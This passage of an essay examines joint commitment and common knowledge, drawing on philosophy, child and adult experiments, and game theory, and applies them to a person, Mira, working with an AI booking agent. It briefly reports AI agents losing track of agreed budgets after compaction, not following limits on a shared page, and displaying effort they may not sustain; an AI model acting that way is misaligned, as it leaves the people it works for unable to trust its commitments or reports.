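The researchers gave online participants one of three versions of a story. In the first, Ned and Olive keep to their plan. In the second, both have secretly given up. In the third, they never had a joint plan and happen to be on the same hill. Participants rated, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that Olive's statement was accurate and that the two had a commitment and an obligation to go to the top. A second experiment replaced "our intention is to" with the more natural "we will". A third used a five-set tennis match, which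 neither player could finish alone, and left out the version without a joint plan. The experiments had 92, 91 and 63 participants. If a joint commitment survives until both partners cancel it, ratings for the first two versions should match.

| Average rating | Plan kept | Both secretly gave up | No joint plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill, "our intention": statement accurate | 4.56 | 2.43 | 2.86 |
| Hill, "our intention": committed | 4.08 | 2.43 | 2.89 |
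| Hill, "we will": statement accurate | 4.50 | 2.44 | 2.71 |
| Hill, "we will": committed | 4.19 | 2.93 | 3.00 |
| Tennis: statement accurate | 3.88 | 3.47 | – |
| Tennis: committed | 3.70 | 2.83 | – |

In the hill scenario, participants treated walkers who had secretly given up much like people who had never had a plan together. Michael and Butterfill report one of the small differences between these two cases, 2.43 against 2.86, as significant, but a difference of that size in groups of about thirty would not normally be. The tennis results fit Gilbert's account better, since the two ratings of the statement did not differ significantly, although participants still saw less commitment when both players privately wanted to stop. The obligation ratings did not differ between versions in any experiment.

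Michael and Butterfill think it would be premature to reject Gilbert's view on this evidence. In their stories both partners give up, so the results don't show whether one partner can cancel alone, which was the original dispute. Participants may also have understood "obligation" as a moral word, too strong for a hike. The accuracy ratings are hard to interpret because Olive has herself decided to turn back when she tells Pam that they are going to the top, so a low rating may only mean that participants thought she was lying. Experiments that measure what people do when a partner wants to leave avoid some of these problems.

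### Whether an AI agent can owe anything

Yao gives little support for the claim that AI systems have no normative commitments, but Gilbert's account suggests an argument for it. A party to a joint commitment must be able to owe the other party its share, and owing someone an action means being answerable to them for it. Current AI agents are not answerable to anyone, so they cannot be parties. Matthew Kropp of the Boston Consulting Group puts the last step in everyday terms in an interview for Rogelberg's *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (2026). He says that nobody can hire or fire an AI system or give it a performance review, so a person has to be responsible for what it does.

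The first premise comes from Gilbert's theory, and Bratman would reject it. If Kopec and Miller's shoppers act together without owing each other anything, a machine might also act together with someone without either owing the other anything. Mira could then share a task with the agent and correct its mistakes, but she would have no right to reproach it.

The second premise depends on what "answerable" means. Kropp seems to mean that someone can impose consequences, but people can owe things that nobody can force them to give. A friend who borrows money and moves abroad still owes it. Gilbert explains owing without mentioning consequences. On her account, the other party must have the standing to make demands, and that standing comes from having made the commitment jointly. So the difficulty is whether a machine can take part in making a joint commitment.

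To enter a joint commitment, Gilbert says, a party must actually be ready to commit as well as say so. On the functional view of intention, an agent that writes that it will wait for approval is ready if it is disposed to wait. But Gilbert also expects the parties to understand that they have bound themselves to each other, and a disposition to wait doesn't show that understanding, since even a thermostat can have one. People who disagree about whether an agent can owe anything may agree on everything it does but disagree about whether it understands a demand as a demand.

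The third premise is partly false. If Mira asks why the lunch is on the wrong day, an agent with good records can trace the mistake, admit it and rebook, which is much of what we want when we call a colleague to account. But the party that answers should be the one that made the commitment. After compaction or in a new session, the model may have no record of what it agreed to, and its apology is then worth no more than the one Yue received. The company that runs the agent does persist and can pay a refund, but that is the company's obligation under a contract, and the agent still owes Mira nothing.

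So the argument leaves open whether a machine could owe anyone anything. It is much stronger against an agent that loses track of its agreements, because such an agent can't treat a later rebuke as being about something it agreed to do.

### A partner without a veto

If an agent did qualify as a party on Gilbert's usual terms, Mira would need its consent to call off her own workshop. Gilbert's theory allows other terms that avoid this absurd result. Partners can begin with an understanding that one of them may end the activity, and they can agree in advance to let one person's decisions settle what they are both committed to. Mira and the agent could work on those terms, with only Mira allowed to cancel or change the task without the other's consent.

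Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes a similarly unequal relation in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). It hopes that Claude might help to solve humanity's problems "not as a tool but as a collaborative and active participant", but the more practical parts of the document heavily qualify this collaboration. Claude acts on behalf of its "principals" and should give weight to their instructions. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude disagrees with, Claude may voice its concerns but should then try to fix it the user's way. It also should not undermine people with the proper authority who tell it to stop.

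Claude's constitution does not require blind obedience, and it ranks ethics above helpfulness, so Claude may decline to take part in something harmful. Gilbert likewise allows that a partner can be morally justified in leaving a joint commitment without the other's consent. But in her account, partners can also hold each other to a harmless plan that one of them no longer likes, and the constitution gives Claude no such power over a user. The constitution describes what Anthropic intends, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always match it.

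Many firms nevertheless describe AI agents as colleagues. In May 2026, *Harvard Business Review* published research on the effects of doing so, by a team that included Kropp and Emma Wiles of Boston University. The team surveyed 1,261 managers and executives in human resources and finance in the United States, Canada and the European Union. Krass reports in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* that 31% already framed AI as a teammate or employee and that 23% said their company listed AI agents on its organisation chart.

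The managers then had 20 minutes to review up to five documents that contained errors. The researchers told one group that the documents came from an AI tool, a second that they came from a human team member called Alex, and a third that they came from an AI team member called Alex-3. In HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles explains that people who make a mistake in a spreadsheet blame themselves, but if they started calling the spreadsheet Steve, they might come to think that Steve had made the mistake.

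Accounts of the results differ. 林 (2026), in *職場將AI當「隊友」反而誤事？*, reports that people who saw the AI as a teammate caught 18% fewer errors, felt 9% less personal responsibility and passed 44% more doubtful work on to others. According to Krass, the differences between the full groups were mostly not statistically significant, and the clear effect was among managers whose organisations already had AI employees. These managers checked work 16% less intensively when they thought it came from Alex-3 rather than an unnamed tool, and they relied more on further reviews by others.

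These managers were a minority of the sample. If they supplied about 23% of the 813 reliable responses, each group had roughly 60 of them, which is few for a result the other managers did not share. The finding gives firms with AI employees a reason to watch how carefully people check the AI's work, but it doesn't show that the word "teammate" makes everyone careless. In fact, managers checked most carefully when they believed a human colleague had written the documents.

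The same managers also shifted responsibility from themselves to the AI. One manager described to the researchers an agent at work called Kevin. When something goes wrong, people ask why Kevin made a mistake, and nobody has to explain why they let Kevin's work through.

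## Experiments on how people hold to a shared task

Surveys like Michael and Butterfill's record what people say about partners who give up. Psychologists have also observed what people do when they could leave a joint task, or when their partner leaves. Some of this work concerns the sense of commitment, which *The Sense of Commitment* (Michael, Sebanz and Knoblich, 2016) describes as a motivation to stay with a joint activity and resist temptations to leave. People can feel it without having promised anything.

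### Children who could walk away

In *Young Children's Understanding of Joint Commitments* (2009), Gräfenhain, Behne, Carpenter and Tomasello had an adult either agree with a child to play a game together or join the child's game without any agreement. The adult then stopped playing. Three-year-olds who had made the agreement were more likely to wait for her or try to bring her back, but two-year-olds reacted much the same either way. In a second experiment, the researchers tempted three- and four-year-olds away from the game. Children who had agreed to play were more likely to acknowledge that they were leaving, for example by looking at the adult or handing her the toy.

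An agreement also affects what children do while they stay in a shared task. In *Three-year-olds' understanding of the consequences of joint commitments* (2013), Gräfenhain, Carpenter and Tomasello had children either commit to assembling a puzzle with a puppet or work on their own puzzle beside it. Children who had committed were more likely to wait for the puppet, help it, and take over its role when necessary, though another measure showed no clear difference.

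*Collaborative partner or social tool?* (2012) points out that a child who calls her partner back may only want the game to work again, and so be treating the partner as a tool for reaching her own goal. Hamann, Warneken and Tomasello (2012), in *Children's Developing Commitments to Joint Goals*, removed that motive. They gave 48 children, aged two and a half or three and a half, an apparatus that took two to work, and arranged for one child in each pair to get her reward early. She then had nothing more to gain, but her partner would get no reward unless she kept working. The older children eagerly kept working and the younger ones did not, although a second study confirmed that the younger ones understood how the task worked. The older children helped less readily when they had not been collaborating, so general kindness doesn't fully explain the result.

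Explicit promises also help with dull work. Kachel, Svetlova and Tomasello (2019) describe an experiment by Kanngiesser and colleagues in which three- and five-year-olds kept at a boring cleaning task for longer if they had promised an adult to do it. Children take longer to understand unstated commitments. Kachel and Tomasello (2019) found that both age groups somewhat resisted bribes to desert a partner, but only the five-year-olds clearly understood that partners can be committed just because they depend on each other and both know it.

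Children also care why a partner stops. In *Three-Year-Olds' Reactions to a Partner's Failure to Perform Her Role* (2018), Kachel, Svetlova and Tomasello had 72 pairs of three-year-olds agree to play a game. The game then stopped for one of three reasons. When the partner deliberately abandoned it, the other child protested that this was wrong, became upset and later told on her. When the partner didn't know how to play, the child tended to teach her. When the apparatus broke, the child blamed the apparatus. Since the game stopped in all three cases, frustration at its ending can't explain why the reactions differed.

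### A look through a tube

Those children had agreed aloud to play. In *Communicative eye contact signals a commitment to cooperate for young children* (2018), Siposova, Tomasello and Carpenter tested whether a look could commit someone in the same way. They used a version of the Stag Hunt, a problem in which each of two hunters can catch a hare alone or try for a stag, which they can catch only together. A hunter who tries for the stag alone gets nothing.

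In the first study, 72 five-year-olds each played with a puppet. A player could roll a marble alone to knock down a small prize, or aim for a large prize that needed both players' marbles. The child could see that the large prize was available but couldn't tell whether the puppet could see it. Before they chose, the woman working the puppet either raised her eyebrows and opened her eyes wide at the child or made neutral eye contact. After the expressive look, 28 of 36 children tried for the large prize, compared with 17 of 36 after the neutral one.

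The puppet always took the small prize, which left the cooperating children with nothing. But only one child in each group protested that this was wrong. One of them, a boy who had seen the expressive look, told the puppet "But you said" and then imitated the look. Siposova and colleagues suspect that the other children blamed themselves for misreading the look. They may have decided afterwards that it meant only that the puppet had seen the large prize.

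The second study used 72 children aged six and seven, an adult partner instead of a puppet, and a large prize that both players could always see. When it was time to decide, the players looked at each other through a tube that showed only the area around their eyes. The partner gave the child either an expressive or a neutral look, then let the child down. The researchers counted protests that used words such as "should" or "wrong" and also mentioned something the partner had communicated. 47% of children made such a protest after the expressive look, compared with 17% after the neutral one.

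Three quarters of the children in both groups said they had expected the partner to cooperate, and all the children had lost the same prize. Siposova and colleagues therefore argue that the look did more than raise expectations because the children understood it as binding. This reading is reasonable, but the design favoured it. A child who had seen only a blank stare had no signal to complain about, so she was less likely to make the kind of protest the researchers counted, however wronged she felt. The children had also just practised the game with a partner who announced her moves aloud, and the researchers had encouraged them to correct her when she did something else. They may have learned that players must do what they announce and then treated the look as an announcement.

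Even so, most of the protesters told the partner to do what she had "said", although she was silent during the test. This makes it easier to believe that Kopec and Miller's shoppers committed themselves with a glance. It also suggests that much depends on the setting, since raised eyebrows mean very little to someone who doesn't know the game.

### Two neighbours and a pile of sand

Adults infer commitment from even less. In *Observing Joint Action* (2016), Michael, Sebanz and Knoblich showed online participants in the United States videos of a man called Peter clearing a pile of sand. His neighbour Thomas, whose way home is blocked, stops to help. In one version, the men form a chain in which one fills a bucket and passes it to the other to empty. In the other, each fills and empties his own bucket. The men take the same number of steps and move the same amount of sand in both versions.

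The 219 participants in the first experiment watched both videos and estimated how long Thomas would go on helping. Their estimates averaged 31.8 minutes for the chain and 29.0 minutes for parallel work, a small effect. Only 13% thought Thomas was obliged to help in the chain, and 12% thought so for parallel work. In another experiment, with 209 people, Thomas's phone rang as the video ended. Those who had seen the chain thought him less likely to take the call, and said they would be less likely to take it themselves. *True grit?* (Székely, McEllin and colleagues, 2026) cites a later study by Ooi and colleagues that also found a greater sense of commitment in the chain.

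Michael and colleagues attribute the effect to social pressure. In a chain, each man times his movements by what he expects of the other, so if one left, the other's effort would be wasted and he would have to plan again. To test this, they asked some of the 376 people in a further experiment to imagine being Thomas. Those people said they would help for longer than others expected Thomas to. If the chain creates the pressure, imagining being Thomas should make more difference when he is in the chain, but they found no significant sign of that. People may have described themselves as more generous than Thomas. That would also explain why people who imagined being Peter said they would expect less help from Thomas.

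The answers about obligation are also less clear than they look. A participant asked whether Thomas had an obligation to help could naturally say that a neighbour who volunteers has none, and still think it wrong of him to walk off while Peter is holding out a full bucket. Participants in the phone experiment did think it less appropriate for Thomas to take the call when he was in the chain.

### A boring game of snake

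Participants in the sand experiments did not have to shovel any sand, but Székely and Michael (2018) measured how long people actually kept going in *Investing in Commitment*. Their participants played a two-person version of the computer game Snake, steering left and right while a partner steered up and down to collect apples. The apples appeared more and more slowly, so each round became duller until the participant pressed a key to end it.

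Before every round, the partner had to unlock the game by solving a captcha, a puzzle in which the user reads distorted characters. Some captchas had 3 characters and took 4 seconds, and others had 12 and took 16 seconds. In the first experiment, an algorithm played the partner's part, but participants believed that a person they had met in the waiting area was playing in the next room. A video of stars appearing one by one represented the partner's work on the captcha.

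The second experiment was the same except that the researchers told participants the truth about the algorithm. In the third, participants solved the captchas themselves, to check whether people simply dislike wasting effort they have already spent. Each experiment had 26 participants. The table gives the average number of seconds they played before ending a round.

| Who solved the captcha | After a hard captcha | After an easy captcha |
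|---|---|---|
| A partner they believed was human | 85.5 | 78.3 |
| A partner they knew was an algorithm | 99.1 | 98.1 |
| The participant | 82.7 | 85.3 |

Only the difference in the first row is statistically significant. Székely and Michael conclude that people feel more committed when they see a partner make an effort, and that this effect disappears when they know nobody is there to make the effort.

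The first half of this conclusion has better support than the second. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that the effects in the first two rows are not reliably different, even though only one of these small experiments found a significant effect. The researchers also excluded people who finished fewer than 16 of the 20 rounds in the time available, which probably removed some of the most persistent players.

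Székely and colleagues report a related effect from a later study, by Chennells and Michael in 2018, in which people worked harder and earned larger joint rewards when a partner seemed to be making more effort. Székely and colleagues' own 2026 experiment was less successful. It used the same captchas but a different task, in which 29 participants pressed a key for every digit except 3. People usually slow down after a mistake on this task, which suggests that they are forcing themselves to concentrate. The researchers predicted that participants would slow down more if their partner had solved a hard captcha.

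They registered two tests of this before collecting data and found no difference in either. They then ran an unplanned analysis of about 6,000 individual trials and did find a difference, but the partner's effort explained less than 0.2% of the variation. The planned tests had only about a 69% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in the snake game, so the null results don't refute the idea. It still seems too early to say how a partner's effort keeps people at a task.

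### Obligation, reputation or reliance

People may keep to a shared task because they owe it to their partners. Tomasello (2025), in *Shared Intentionality*, follows Gilbert in tracing this obligation to a joint commitment, which people may make at the start because they could be tempted to leave. This fits the children well, because they behaved differently after an agreement and protested when a partner broke one. It doesn't explain the snake game, in which participants kept playing a boring game because their partner, a stranger, had typed a twelve-character captcha. Participants had the same arrangement with their partner in every round, so if they owed the partner anything, they owed it as much after a short captcha as after a long one.

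People may instead want to protect their reputation. On this view, a partner who works hard shows that the task matters to her, so she will be more disappointed if you leave and less likely to choose you again. That would explain the snake game results and why captchas solved by an algorithm made no clear difference. One test would be to let people stop without their partner ever finding out who had stopped. But Székely and colleagues describe an evolved habit of responding to signs that a relationship is at stake. Such a habit could operate even when nobody is watching, so evidence against conscious calculation would not rule it out.

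A third possibility is that people respond to being relied on. Thomas seems more committed in the chain because Peter's next movement depends on his. However, the children in Siposova's second study had all relied on their partner, and they complained more when she had invited them to. Unless this result only reflects how the researchers counted protests, the invitation matters as well as the reliance. Scanlon's principle about the expectations we intentionally create and Gilbert's theory would both predict this, the latter because raising one's eyebrows at the right moment expresses readiness.

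People may also want to be fair. *Effort-based decision making in joint action* (Székely, Butterfill and Michael, 2024) reports evidence that a sense of fairness leads people to match a partner's effort. Fairness could also have motivated Hamann's three-year-olds, who had their own reward and could see that their partner had none. These motives can operate together, and most of the experiments weren't designed to separate them. Obligation seems to be the strongest explanation where partners have made an agreement, while the other motives better explain why people respond to effort and coordination when the agreement stays the same.

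### When the partner is a machine

In *The perception of a robot partner's effort elicits a sense of commitment*, Szekely, Powell and colleagues (2019) repeated the snake game with participants who believed they were connected over the internet to a humanoid robot. Participants played for longer when the robot seemed to have made more effort. This suggests that people can become committed to machines, although the earlier experiment with the algorithm might suggest otherwise. It may be easier to imagine a robot trying hard than an algorithm, but a proper comparison would randomly assign people from the same pool to one or the other.

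People also notice when a robot changes. In *A humanoid robot's effortful adaptation boosts partners' commitment* (2022), participants had to repeat a demonstration when a robot called iCub had not understood it. They put more effort into repeating it if iCub had earlier adapted to them, but only if it had not been adapting when they first met it.

Powell and Michael, in *Feeling committed to a robot*, want to find ways to deliberately influence people's sense of commitment to a robot. This sense of commitment may make people more patient with a robot that isn't working smoothly, more willing to teach it, and more vigilant when it works so well that the task becomes boring. Mira's agent, for example, will do better if she takes the time to explain what she wants, and better still if she keeps checking its bookings.

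But Michael and Salice (2016) point out in *The Sense of Commitment in Human–Robot Interaction* that a sense of commitment can also make people more willing to rely on what a partner will contribute. Another person's effort is some reason to rely on them, because people don't usually work hard at things they are about to abandon. An AI agent's apparent effort is much weaker evidence that it will continue. A program can display a progress bar or a long list of venues it has searched whether or not it will still be looking for a room tomorrow. In the snake game, a video of some stars was enough to keep people playing.

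Close coordination can mislead people in a similar way. Suppose Mira and the agent spend an afternoon on the programme, and it answers each of her changes within seconds. They are working like the men in the chain, so she may come to expect it to stay with the task. But its quick replies show only that it has her latest message, not whether it will still have the budget she set last week after the next compaction. Yue said afterwards that her agent's smooth work on the test inbox had made her overconfident.

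The experiments on leaving suggest that it is more useful for an agent to acknowledge when it is leaving a task. Three-year-olds who had agreed to play tended to acknowledge that they were going, even when they left for something better. The adults in Gomez-Lavin and Rachar's survey likewise tended to expect notice. Bonalumi, Siposova and colleagues (2023), in *Should I stay or should I go?*, add that collaborating well includes knowing when to release a partner. Mira can do that only if she knows that the agent wants to stop or has already stopped.

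Mira also needs to know why the agent has stopped looking for a room. In Kachel's study, three-year-olds protested when a partner wouldn't play, taught a partner who didn't know how, and blamed the apparatus when it broke. Mira can telephone the venue if the booking site is down, tell the agent whether the speaker needs a stage if it doesn't know, or tell it to go back to the search if it has switched to other work. If the agent reports only that it found no room, she won't know which of these to do.

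## How much each partner must know about what the other knows

An explanation of why work has stopped helps only if the other partner receives it, and sometimes only if the sender knows they have. When the speaker says she can come only on Friday, Mira and the agent must each decide whether to move their half of the arrangements. If only one of them does, the talk will be on Friday and the lunch on Thursday. So each needs to know what the other knows, including what the other knows about them.

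### Three ways to know about Friday

*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) defines what it means for computers in a network to know something. On its usual definition, an agent knows a fact if the fact is true in every situation the agent can't tell apart from its present one. This depends only on the information the agent has, so we can apply it to a person or a program without deciding whether either is aware of anything.

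Let F be the fact that the speaker can come only on Friday, and let E mean "everyone knows that". Then EF means that Mira and the agent both know F, E²F means that they both know that they both know F, and E³F means that they both know E²F.

With private knowledge, both know F but neither knows that the other does, so EF is true but E²F is false. For example, the speaker might telephone Mira with the new date while the agent finds it on the speaker's website. Mira may then book a room herself because she thinks the agent is still planning for Thursday.

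With shared knowledge, some of the higher levels hold too. Suppose Mira forwards the speaker's message and the agent replies that it has read it. Once she has the reply, each knows that the other knows, so E²F is true. But the agent can't tell whether its reply arrived. As far as it knows, she may think it hasn't read the message and may be about to book a room herself, so E³F is false.

F is common knowledge if everyone knows F (EF), everyone knows that everyone knows F (E²F), and so on without end. The obvious way to make F common knowledge is to say it in front of everyone, for example on a call that Mira and the agent have both joined.

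A public announcement can matter even when everyone already knows what it says. In a puzzle that Halpern and Moses discuss, Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see only the other's. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, which both already know. He then asks repeatedly whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy. The first time, both say no. Alice then reasons that if her forehead were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and would have said yes, so she must be muddy. Bob reasons the same way, and the second time both say yes.

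Without the announcement, they would have gone on saying no forever, because Alice couldn't assume that Bob knew about any mud. It would not have helped if their father had told each child the same thing privately.

### Two generals and a messenger

Alice and Bob need only E², but the coordinated attack problem, which the computer scientist Jim Gray introduced in 1978, requires every level. Two generals are camped on opposite hills with the enemy in the valley between them. They will win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone will lose, so neither will attack unless he is sure the other will. They can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture on the way. That night, the messenger gets through every time.

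1. General A sends the message "Let's attack at dawn", and B receives it. A doesn't know that it arrived, so he won't attack yet.
2. B sends the messenger back with an acknowledgement, and A receives it. Now A knows that B knows. But B doesn't know that the acknowledgement arrived, and he knows that A won't attack without it, so B won't attack either.
3. A acknowledges the acknowledgement. This reassures B about the previous message, but A can't be sure that the new one arrived.

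Each delivery adds one level of knowledge but leaves the latest sender unsure whether the message arrived. No plan can get both generals to attack while guaranteeing that neither attacks alone. Suppose one could, and take the smallest number of deliveries after which both attack. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived, so the other general must attack even if it doesn't, or the sender would attack alone. One fewer delivery would therefore have been enough, which contradicts the assumption that this number was the smallest. The number can't be zero either, because B would then never have heard of the attack.

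Halpern and Moses prove two general results that explain this. First, generals who are guaranteed to attack together must have common knowledge that they are attacking. Second, if messages can fail to arrive, sending them can't make anything common knowledge that wouldn't have become so anyway. (If everyone can see the same clock, it can still become common knowledge that it is five o'clock.) So the generals never attack, even if they require only that whenever one attacks, the other eventually does too.

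Reliable delivery doesn't create common knowledge either if its timing is uncertain. Suppose every message arrives either at once or after exactly one second. The sender must wait a second to be sure that the receiver has it. The receiver doesn't know when that second began, so the sender must wait another second to be sure that the receiver knows the sender is sure, and so on for ever. Halpern and Moses conclude that, strictly speaking, new common knowledge never arises in practical computer networks or among people in the same room, who can't be certain that they all took in a remark at the same instant.

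Yet networks and families coordinate all the time. Halpern and Moses explain that most tasks don't require perfectly simultaneous action. Often everyone only needs to learn something within a few seconds of each other, or by a given time on their own clocks. If Mira's messages always arrive within the hour, she can write at ten that the date will be Friday, starting from noon. Both will know by noon, and neither has to act at exactly the same moment as the other.

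### Eighty per cent sure

The generals also insist on certainty, which people rarely do. Suppose that Mira and the agent each gain 1 if both switch to Friday. Whoever switches alone loses 4, and whoever doesn't switch gets 0. If the agent thinks that Mira will switch with probability p, its expected gain from switching is p − 4(1 − p), or 5p − 4. This is above 0 only if p is above 0.8, so the agent should switch only if it is more than 80% confident that Mira will.

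The agent can't work out p just from whether Mira has heard the news, because she faces the same choice and also needs to be 80% confident. Suppose the agent is 95% sure that she has heard, but sees only a 70% chance that she trusts it to switch if she has. The chance that she will switch is then 0.95 × 0.7, or about 67%, which is below 80%, so the agent should stay with Thursday. They might both know about Friday and prefer it, but still hold the workshop on Thursday.

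This can happen even after many messages. In *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989), only one of two players learns which situation they are in, and their computers then confirm each other's messages automatically. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, *Rubinstein's Proof*, there is a 51% chance that no message goes out, which in the workshop example means that the speaker keeps to Thursday. Otherwise Mira's computer tells the agent, the agent's computer confirms, Mira's confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message goes missing. Suppose 1% of messages go missing, and switching is a mistake if the speaker keeps to Thursday.

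If the agent receives nothing, the speaker is about 99% likely to be coming on Thursday, so the agent doesn't switch. Suppose Mira's computer has sent the news but received no confirmation. Either her message was lost (a 1% chance), or it arrived and the confirmation was lost (a 0.99% chance). She should therefore think it slightly more likely than not that the agent never got the news. She is then less than 50% confident that it will switch, and she needs to be 80% confident, so she doesn't switch either.

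The agent may have received her message but no answer to its own confirmation. By the same calculation, Mira probably didn't get the confirmation. If she didn't, she won't switch, so the agent shouldn't either. The argument repeats at every step, so neither partner would ever switch, even though the computers would send about a hundred messages on average before one went missing.

### A rule for when to stop confirming

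*Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* (Morris and Shin, 1996) shows that the problem almost disappears if both players can be relied on to follow a fixed rule. Suppose Mira always switches when the speaker needs Friday, and the agent switches if it receives at least one message. When the speaker does need Friday, they succeed 99% of the time and Mira switches alone 1% of the time, which is worth 0.99 − 0.04 = 0.95 on average.

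If Mira waits for a confirmation before switching, the average falls to about 0.94, because the risk moves from her message to the agent's confirmation. If the confirmation goes missing, the agent switches alone. It would be better for her to resend her message if she gets no reply. If she sends it twice and each copy has an independent 1% chance of going missing, the chance that the agent receives neither falls to 1 in 10,000.

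The unravelling in Rubinstein's game depends on the players being selfish. Morris and Shin suggest that computers usually aren't, because they follow the rules given to them. Mira and the agent may not be either. A selfish player who stays with Thursday loses nothing when the other switches alone, but if the agent wrongly books Friday with Mira's money, she pays for it even if she stays with Thursday. If both partners lose 4 whenever one switches alone, staying with Thursday is no longer safe, and the confidence each needs to switch falls from 80% to 4/9, or about 44%. Mira's confidence after one unanswered message is just under 50%, which is now enough. A shared goal can therefore make some further confirmations unnecessary, provided that the agent counts her losses as its own.

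Partners who can't rely on each other in this way need something closer to common knowledge. In *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, Monderer and Samet (1989) replaced knowledge with belief held with at least some probability p. Morris (1999) explains in *Approximate common knowledge revisited* that a fact is common p-belief between two people if both believe it with probability at least p, both believe with probability at least p that they both do, and so on.

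Monderer and Samet found a finite test for common p-belief, so there is no need to check an endless list of beliefs about beliefs. An event is p-evident if, whenever it happens, both people believe with probability at least p that it has happened. A fact is common p-belief if some p-evident event has happened and, whenever that event happens, both people believe the fact with probability at least p.

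Suppose Mira and the agent keep a shared page for the workshop, and each has a 95% chance of reading a new entry before acting, whatever the other does. The p-evident event is that both have read the entry about Friday. When both have, Mira knows that she has read it and is 95% sure that the agent has, and the agent is equally sure of her. The move to Friday is then common 0.95-belief. If each plans to switch after reading the entry, each is confident enough in the other to go ahead without thinking through further levels.

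The email exchange never gets this far, because one computer is always waiting for a reply that hasn't come, and its owner should think the last message more likely than not went missing. Morris points out that extra information can reduce common p-belief. The automatic confirmations do this, because without them Mira would not expect a reply and could stay 99% sure that her message had arrived. It also isn't enough for each person to be confident about the other's confidence one step at a time. Someone can be 80% sure of each of two things without being 80% sure of both, and Morris shows that such step-by-step beliefs can hold almost all the time while common p-belief never does.

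According to Morris and Shin, self-interested players with finitely many options can coordinate approximately if and only if they have common p-belief with p close enough to 1. With a continuous range of options, this may not be sufficient. Morris and Shin describe a game in which everyone wants to act as much like everyone else as possible, and the only stable outcome is for everyone to do the same thing every time, even when another choice would be better for all. People planning a workshop usually avoid this problem by letting one person choose the day.

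### Whether partners need common knowledge at all

Bratman includes common knowledge among his conditions because partners need it to plan together. To fit my plans to yours, I have to take your intentions into account, and I can do that only if I know about them. Partners also argue and bargain about how to carry out their shared activity. They can begin a discussion with "since we're holding it on Friday" only if they both treat the Friday plan as settled and out in the open.

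The first of these reasons supports requiring much less than common knowledge. Mira can plan around the agent's intention if she knows what it is, and perhaps also that the agent knows hers. Adding more levels of knowledge about what the other knows, up to a sixth for example, wouldn't obviously improve her plans.

Blomberg (2016), in *Common Knowledge and Reductionism about Shared Agency*, argues that philosophers have mostly taken for granted that shared intention requires common knowledge of each other's intentions. He argues that reductionists, who explain shared intention in terms of ordinary individual intentions, should drop this condition. In his view, people without such common knowledge can still be jointly responsible for what they do and treat each other as partners rather than as tools.

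A simple example supports him. Suppose Mira sees in the agent's log that it is moving the catering to Friday, and the agent finds her email telling the speaker that Friday is fine. Neither realises that the other has looked. Each counts on the other, fits its own arrangements around the other's, and would help if something went wrong. It would be odd to deny that they organised the workshop together just because neither knew what the other had read. But their arrangement is fragile, because neither can raise a problem with the other's plans without first explaining how they know about them.

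Lederman (2017) goes further in *Uncommon Knowledge*, arguing that people never have common knowledge, or any approximation of it, even when they are looking at the same object or have just discussed something explicitly. In his central example, two people can see that a sailboat's mast is about three metres tall. Things look slightly different to different people, so for all the first person knows, the mast looks a centimetre shorter to the second. For all the second person would then know, it looks another centimetre shorter to the first. After 200 such steps, the chain reaches a mast that looks only one metre tall. So it isn't common knowledge even that the mast is taller than a metre, although it would be absurd for either person to doubt it.

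Lederman's argument depends on the claim that a person can never rule out a small difference in how things look to someone else. Critics can reject that claim or, as Nagel (2024) does in *Common knowledge and its limits*, object to the picture of knowledge as a stack of separate levels. She argues that people have common knowledge when they are united in a single state of mind whose contents must be true, and that two-way signals such as eye contact make this possible. This would explain why a look through a tube could have such an effect on Siposova's children, but it is of little help to Mira and an agent that read each other's messages hours apart.

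If Lederman is right, everyone who meets a friend for lunch does so without common knowledge, so acting together can't require it. Even if he is wrong, Blomberg may be right that partners can do without it. In both cases, Mira needs enough confidence in the agent to justify risking what she could lose.

### Loudspeakers and spilt coffee

People behave differently when news is public. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015), researchers had paid little attention to cooperation that benefits both partners. In 2014, Kyle Thomas, Peter DeScioli, Omar Haque and Steven Pinker published experiments based on the Stag Hunt, in which players could earn a guaranteed profit by working alone or a larger one if both partners chose to cooperate. Some pairs heard about the payoffs over a loudspeaker, some from a messenger who told both partners, and in others each partner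 was told separately. More people chose to cooperate after the loudspeaker announcement than after either of the other two methods.

This fits the theory, but people might simply have learned to cooperate when they hear a loudspeaker. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) note in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* that corals use the full moon to time the release of their eggs and sperm together, without thinking about what other corals know. To test whether people do infer what others know, the researchers asked them about characters in stories.

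In their second study, 57 participants watched cartoons of two library guards, Edward and Sally, who see a student spill coffee. In one version, the guards stand in the open and see each other see the spill. In another, they see it from separate aisles and don't see each other. Participants then read a sentence about what Sally knows that Edward knows, with 18 layers of knowledge, too many for anyone to be expected to follow. They chose among three commentators: one who thought such beliefs held for any number of layers, one who thought they did not, and one who had no idea.

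After the public spill, 89.5% agreed with the first commentator, compared with 17.5% after the private one. The difference was smaller in an earlier study that gave 60 participants written stories. In that study, 63.3% accepted the 18 layers after a public event, compared with 23.3% when only one character knew about the other.

The studies are small, and a participant who agreed with the first commentator may have meant only that both guards obviously knew. But this would still be a useful shortcut, rather like a p-evident event, since it lets people go straight from "we both saw that" to acting on it. People also use it when they shouldn't. In the second study, participants put their certainty about beliefs with two to six layers at 30% to 36% after the private spill, when it should have been zero. Two of the researchers made a similar mistake while designing the studies, assuming that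 a one-sided story justified two layers of belief until the third noticed the error.

Mira can easily make this mistake with an agent, because the chat she reads is not the same as the context the model works from. She set a budget last week and can still see her message in the chat, so the budget feels like something they both know.

### A page they can both read

Halpern and Moses point out that if processors share a memory and know only what is in it, anything one of them knows is common knowledge among them. A shared page for the workshop, with its date, budget and limits, could give Mira and her agent something close to this. But the agent would have to read the page before acting rather than rely on its copy from last week. It would also have to follow what it read, which the agent in Wang and colleagues' experiment did not always do.

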